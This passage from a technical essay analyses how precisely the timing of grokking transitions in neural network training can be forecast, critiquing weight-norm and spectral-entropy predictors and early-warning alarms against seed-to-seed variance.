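This is the forecast floor. Var(T | I) is the variance that remains among runs with the same information, and E averages it over all runs. It is related to the total variance by

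Var(T) = E[Var(T | I)] + Var(E[T | I])

The last term is the variance that the information explains. A forecaster can always ignore extra information, so adding to I never shrinks this term or raises the floor.

However, new information can increase the uncertainty about a particular run. In Hu and colleagues' modified image classifier, knowing which path a run took removes about half of the variance in T on average, but learning that it took the slow path would raise the standard deviation from about 2,400 steps to 3,010.

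Suppose that T is normally distributed with a mean of 10,000 steps. At Kataria's median CV of 8%, the best forecast from settings alone has a 95% interval of ±1,570 steps. At 18%, the CV Kataria gives for the edge of grokking, the interval is ±3,530 steps. If the forecaster also measures an early signal whose correlation with T is *r*, that signal explains a fraction r² of the variance, so the interval's width is multiplied by √(1 − r²).

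| Correlation of the signal with T | 95% interval at a CV of 8% | 95% interval at a CV of 18% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1,570 steps | ±3,530 steps |
| 0.5 | ±1,360 steps | ±3,060 steps |
| 0.7 | ±1,120 steps | ±2,520 steps |
| 0.9 | ±680 steps | ±1,540 steps |
| 0.99 | ±220 steps | ±500 steps |

A signal with a correlation of 0.5 hardly helps, and even 0.9 leaves 44% of the original width.

These intervals assume that the forecaster knows the mean and standard deviation exactly, but forecasters usually estimate them from a few pilot runs. If five pilot runs have a mean of 10,000 steps and a standard deviation of 800, the 95% interval for the next run is ±2,430 steps. With thirty pilot runs and the same mean and standard deviation, it is ±1,660. With few pilot runs, much of the uncertainty therefore comes from not knowing the distribution of T, and more pilot runs can reduce that part.

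### From the settings to a complete replay

Knowing the starting weights should reduce the minimum forecast error in some tasks. In sparse parity learning, for example, runs that shared their starting weights also had similar transition times. To use them, a forecaster has to convert thousands of weights into a number of steps. One way is to train several networks from the same starting weights with different data orders and average their transition times, but each of these runs takes as much compute as the run being forecast. A known data order is also difficult to convert into a number of steps, for the same reason.

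Measurements taken during a run can make the forecast much more precise. In the single-neuron model with 10,000 inputs and the fastest learning rate, the standard deviation of T is 26% of the mean if the forecaster knows only the settings. If the forecaster also measures the overlap with the hidden direction about halfway to the mean transition time, the remaining uncertainty for a median run is only about 3% of the mean, because later noise has less time to grow. The loss has fallen by just 0.5% at that point, so the information needed for a good forecast is in the weights long before it is visible in the loss curve. However, the forecaster can measure the overlap only if they already know the hidden direction.

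If a network finds the solution by chance alone, watching the run doesn't improve the forecast, because the remaining wait is always as uncertain as it was at the start.

Finally, if the forecaster knows the settings, the starting weights and the full data order, only numerical noise is still random. This noise mattered for Ootani's networks, but it seems to have mattered much less in the experiments for *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*. When the researchers interrupted runs and resumed them from saved copies, all recorded quantities stayed within one part in a million of those in uninterrupted runs. A complete replay on the same machine would presumably have given almost exactly the same T.

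If the order of every addition is also fixed, nothing random is left and the forecast floor is zero. This floor assumes unlimited computation. A forecaster who knows the software, the data and the seed has enough information to determine T, but may have no faster way to find it than to train the network.

Two kinds of uncertainty are therefore easy to confuse. Some differences between runs are random given what the forecaster knows, and only more information can reduce that uncertainty. Others follow from what the forecaster already knows, but the forecaster hasn't computed them. A shortcut for that computation would reduce the second kind of uncertainty. One example would be a measurement on the plateau that takes little compute and shows how far the network has progressed. Two grokking predictors published in 2026, both from the same research group, attempt such a measurement.

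### A forecast from the size of the weights

*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* describes a forecast made at the step T_mem, when training accuracy first reaches 99%. By then the gradients are small, and weight decay gradually shrinks the weights. The sum of all squared weights, V, falls roughly exponentially, and the network generalizes at about the time when V reaches a threshold V*. This gives

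T − T_mem ≈ ln(V_mem / V*) / (2κηω)

where V_mem is the value of V at step T_mem, η is the learning rate and ω is the weight decay. The constant κ would be 1 for plain gradient descent. The experiments used the optimizer AdamW, which shrinks the weights about four times more slowly. The researchers estimated κ = 0.252 and V* = 2,501 from ten runs that shared one learning rate, weight decay and modulus, and then kept both constants fixed.

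In the main configuration η is 0.001, ω is 1 and V_mem is about 11,800, so the formula gives a delay of about 3,080 steps. The networks in one set of three runs fitted their training data by about step 200 and grokked at about step 3,000, a delay of 2,800 steps.

The researchers tested the formula on 26 runs of the same kind of network with other learning rates or weight decays. The longest delay was 41 times the shortest, and the mean percentage error was 17.7%. The mean error rose to 23.3% over 46 runs that also included a different architecture and other moduli. The largest error, 69.5%, was for the smallest modulus, 53, which had only about 1,124 training examples.

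The paper compares the formula's 17.7% error with a seed-to-seed CV of about 20% in the configuration used for calibration. It calls the 20% a floor and explains the lower error by saying that seed noise partly averages out over 26 runs. But more runs make the estimate of the average error more precise and don't reduce the error. The two numbers also measure different things. A CV of 20% corresponds to a minimum percentage error of about 16%, so the formula's error is slightly above the floor, as it should be. That floor may be too high, since the calibration runs included two architectures and two tasks. If the 20% describes all ten runs together, some of it comes from those differences rather than the seed.

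An error this close to the floor means that the formula carries over well from one learning rate or weight decay to another. Testing whether it can also distinguish between seeds requires many runs with the same settings, and the paper includes such a test with 29 seeds of a two-layer transformer. These networks reached 95% test accuracy after 2,998 ± 528 steps, a CV of 18%. The formula, with constants fitted to 20 of these seeds, had a mean error of 15.1% over all 29. Predicting the same well-chosen number of steps for every seed would give an error of about 14%, so the formula did no better than a constant.

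This is not surprising, because V_mem is the only measurement in the formula that differs between seeds after they have fitted their training data, and the formula uses only its logarithm. In the main configuration, a 10% higher V_mem lengthens the predicted delay by only 190 steps, about 6%. Kataria found almost no correlation (0.06) between weight size at memorization and grokking time, although that comparison covered different settings.

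An intervention also casts doubt on the role of V_mem. The researchers multiplied all the weights by 0.9 as soon as the network had fitted its training data, which reduces V by 19%. The formula predicts that this makes grokking happen about 420 steps earlier. In three pairs of runs, it happened a median of 80 steps later, with a 95% interval from 353 steps earlier to 419 steps later. The researchers' explanation is that the weights must also change direction, which rescaling doesn't do.

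The rate at which the weights shrink looks more useful. Among 20 of the two-layer networks, the fitted rate κ had a correlation of −0.81 with T, and fitting κ separately for each run reduced the error from 15.1% to 5.1%. Kataria also reports that networks whose weights shrank faster grokked sooner. But the fits of κ used data almost up to the transition, so this isn't yet a forecast. A fair test would estimate κ from an early part of the decline, such as the first third, and use it to predict T.

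### Two figures for the same rate

The variation in κ between seeds is less clear than the paper suggests. The main text gives a coefficient of variation of at most 15% in each of four architectures, but an appendix gives 32% for 13 seeds of the main configuration.

The lower figure is lower partly because it is a median over configurations. The median is 14% for the one-layer transformer, and a single configuration can be well above that. Most configurations also had only three seeds, and so few runs often understate the spread. But this can't explain the whole difference. If the true CV were 32% in every configuration, there would be only about a 0.3% chance of at least 7 of 13 groups of three runs having a measured CV of 14% or less.

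The 32% may come from faulty data. According to a footnote, an earlier version of the dataset contained exact duplicates of runs in the main configuration, and the corrected calibration set has only three distinct runs of the one-layer transformer on addition. In the group of 13, the lower quartile and the median of κ are both 0.27, as one would expect if several entries were copies. But later experiments added more runs with the same settings, so all 13 may have been distinct.

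The larger experiments are a better guide. The CV of κ was 15% over 29 seeds of one two-layer transformer and 10% over 30 seeds of another. These figures depend on how the researchers fit κ. An earlier analysis of ten seeds of the first transformer gave a CV of 58%, because the fits included a period after the main decline when the weights grew again in some runs.

That period also shows how strongly the floor can depend on the definition of T. All 29 networks reached 95% test accuracy between steps 2,040 and 4,240. Twenty of them reached 99% by step 4,760, but the other nine took between 5,700 and 46,880 steps. In those nine, the weights shrank too far and then slowly grew back, while test accuracy mostly stayed between 95% and 98%. The CV of T is 18% for the 95% threshold and more than 100% for the 99% threshold, so a forecast of when a run reaches 99%, made from settings alone, would need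 a very wide interval.

A later measurement can narrow the forecast. The further V fell after the network reached 95%, the longer the network took to reach 99%. A power law in the depth of this fall explained 87% of the variance in the logarithm of the extra delay. A forecaster could wait until V starts to rise again and then estimate the remaining time from the depth of the fall.

### A forecast from spectral entropy

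The other predictor measures how the activity in a network's last hidden layer is distributed. Take the *d* principal directions of this activity, and let pₖ be the share of its variance along direction *k*. The normalized spectral entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln d

It is 1 if the activity varies equally in all directions and 0 if it varies in only one. In the ten main runs for *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, H started at about 0.78 and fell to 0.609 on average by the time of grokking. The forecast for the remaining time is

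remaining steps ≈ 245,000 · (H − 0.609)^1.65

At H = 0.75 this gives about 9,700 steps, and at H = 0.70 about 4,700.

The mean error of 4.1% reported in the paper's abstract doesn't measure how well the method forecasts grokking in advance, because it is the error of a forecast made one step before grokking. Predicting at that point that grokking is happening now would be more accurate. Even if "one step" means one evaluation interval, which was 200 steps, that prediction would be off by about 1.4% of the mean grokking time of 14,360 steps.

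The paper recommends an interval of ±6,000 steps for forecasts made at any time on the plateau. Across ten seeds, the 95% interval for the mean grokking time is 12,140 to 17,100 steps, which implies a standard deviation between seeds of roughly 4,000 steps. Predicting the mean for every seed would therefore require an interval of about ±8,000 steps, so the entropy method seems to narrow the interval by about a quarter.

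Even that may be too favorable, because the ±6,000 steps come from errors pooled over the whole plateau, including forecasts made shortly before grokking, when little time remained. Early forecasts are probably less accurate. The researchers compared entropy with six other predictors, such as the size of the weights and its rate of change, but not with the simplest one, the mean grokking time minus the steps already completed. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much of the method's success comes from entropy and how much from there being less time left later in a run.

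The paper also reports an average advance warning of 12,370 steps, counted from the first forecast within 20% of the true grokking time. This measure is generous because it counts from that forecast even if later ones move out of range. Nobody can identify that forecast during the run, since the true time is still unknown. Some constant forecasts would also score well. For example, a forecast of 14,360 steps, made before training begins, is within 20% of the true time for every run that groks between about steps 12,000 and 17,900.

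The threshold varies between seeds. In a replication with five seeds, three networks grokked while their entropy H was still above 0.609, the threshold that the paper describes every run as crossing before it groks. One of the three grokked at H = 0.654. When its entropy was 0.70, the forecast would have been 4,700 steps using the paper's threshold, but the same formula gives 1,500 steps using the network's own threshold.

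The replication also had one very late run. Four seeds grokked between steps 9,200 and 12,300, and the fifth at step 26,500, which gives a CV of 49%. Without the late run, the CV would be about 12%.

The table compares both predictors with simple alternatives.

| Forecast | Time of forecast | Error | Error of a simple alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights, 26 runs with new settings | Training data just fitted | 17.7% on average | Mean T of each setting: about 16%, if the CV is 20% |
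| Size of the weights, 29 seeds with the same settings | Training data just fitted | 15.1% on average | Same answer for every seed: about 14% |
| Spectral entropy, last forecast | One step before grokking | 4.1% on average | "Now": at most about 1.4% |
| Spectral entropy, all forecasts | Any time on the plateau | Standard deviation of 3,000 steps | Mean T for every seed: about 4,000 steps |

Only the entropy method appears to have a forecast error smaller than the spread between seeds, and its advantage is modest and uncertain. The formula based on the size of the weights is still useful for forecasting in settings that nobody has tried, where the mean T in the table's last column isn't available.

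### Early warnings

Some methods only try to raise an alarm before a transition. This is easier than predicting when it will happen, and a long lead time can be misleading. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* describes an alarm for networks that translate simple commands into sequences of actions. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports a close relation (R² = 0.990) between lead time and grokking time in 11 runs:

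lead time = 0.149 · T^1.18

But T ranged from about 1,700 to 115,000 steps, mostly because the learning rates differed by a factor of 100. In the slowest runs the alarm came after only 2.6% of training, so the lead time nearly equaled T, which makes a close relation between the two almost automatic. For a run that groks at step 115,000, the formula gives a lead time of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before the start of training. With only three seeds spread over five learning rates, the result shows little about differences between seeds.

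An alarm can also have a long lead time because it goes off too easily. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) therefore reports lead times together with the false-alarm rate, and tests its alarm on new seeds, with 5 runs that grokked and 12 that didn't. This is the right design, but 12 runs without grokking are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if none of them had set off the alarm, the true rate could have been as high as 26%.

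Spectral measures can give false alarms. In a simpler network without attention, spectral entropy fell to 0.15, far below the threshold, but the network still hadn't generalized after 80,000 steps. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* reports that its label-free spectral indicator failed a confirmation test, but claims that other signals can forecast transitions in individual seeds, with calibrated intervals. If other groups can reproduce this result, it would be direct evidence that information from a run lowers the floor on forecast error.

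### Large runs that happen only once

A very large model usually has just one training run, so nobody can measure the variance of T at that size. The variance still describes the forecaster's uncertainty about T, because any of many possible runs with these settings could take place. One outcome isn't enough to tell whether a 95% interval was too narrow or too wide, but across forecasts for many different large runs, about 95% of the intervals should contain the outcome.

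The estimate of the spread has to come from smaller models, and the spread may change with size. In the simple models of plateaus, it can shrink or grow as networks get larger, and Baherwani and colleagues' comparison of Pythia sizes doesn't settle the question.

Small changes in architecture can also change the spread greatly. The nine very late runs in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* came from a two-layer transformer without layer normalization. None of the 30 seeds of another two-layer transformer, which had layer normalization, produced a run that late. Although both networks have about 420,000 parameters, the CV from one would have been a very poor predictor of the spread in the other.

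For large models, the error in the expected transition time may matter more than the spread between seeds. Aoyama and colleagues' data on induction heads are compatible with a model making the transition anywhere from 45% earlier to 78% later than one 100 times smaller. That range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.30 in ln T, compared with about 0.095 between seeds. The two combine to √(0.30² + 0.095²) ≈ 0.31, so knowing the seed's effect exactly would hardly narrow the forecast interval.

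Kataria's grokking law has a similar problem even without extrapolation. It explains 73% of the variance in ln T across settings, and the rest corresponds to a typical error of about a factor of 2.3. A version with interactions between settings, tested on runs left out of the fit, has a typical error of about a factor of 2. Both errors are many times larger than the 8% variation between seeds. Kataria attributes about half of the unexplained variance to settings outside the sweep, but settings that stay constant can't cause differences between runs. A more likely cause is that a simple power law doesn't describe the effects of the settings accurately enough.

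Researchers can estimate part of the spread in a large run directly by saving a checkpoint on the plateau and continuing several copies from it, each with a different order for the remaining data. The variance of T among the copies estimates Var(T | the run so far), apart from the small contribution of numerical noise. Every copy has to run until its transition, so this is practical only if the plateau is a small part of training. Researchers also have to know that the network is on a plateau for the ability in question.

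### What a forecast should report

A forecaster should specify the measure and threshold that define the transition, because the floor on forecast error can differ greatly between 95% and 99% accuracy. They should also report the training step at which they made the forecast and the information they used. The forecast should give an interval on a logarithmic scale and the probability that no transition occurs within the training budget. For example, with a median of 10,000 steps and a known CV of 8%, the 95% interval is about 8,550 to 11,700 steps. If the forecaster estimates both the median and the CV from five pilot runs, the interval widens to about 7,800 to 12,800 steps.

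Readers also need to know where the assumed spread comes from, including the number of seeds, the size of the models and how many runs never made the transition. A forecast for a large model should give the uncertainty from extrapolation separately from the spread between seeds, because running more seeds of a small model improves only the estimate of that spread.

Anyone who claims to forecast individual runs should test the method on new seeds with fixed settings and compare its forecasts, at several points on the plateau, with the mean transition time of earlier seeds. At each point, both the test and the mean should include only runs that hadn't yet made the transition. Otherwise the mean would include early transition times that the forecaster can already rule out, and the method would look better than it is.
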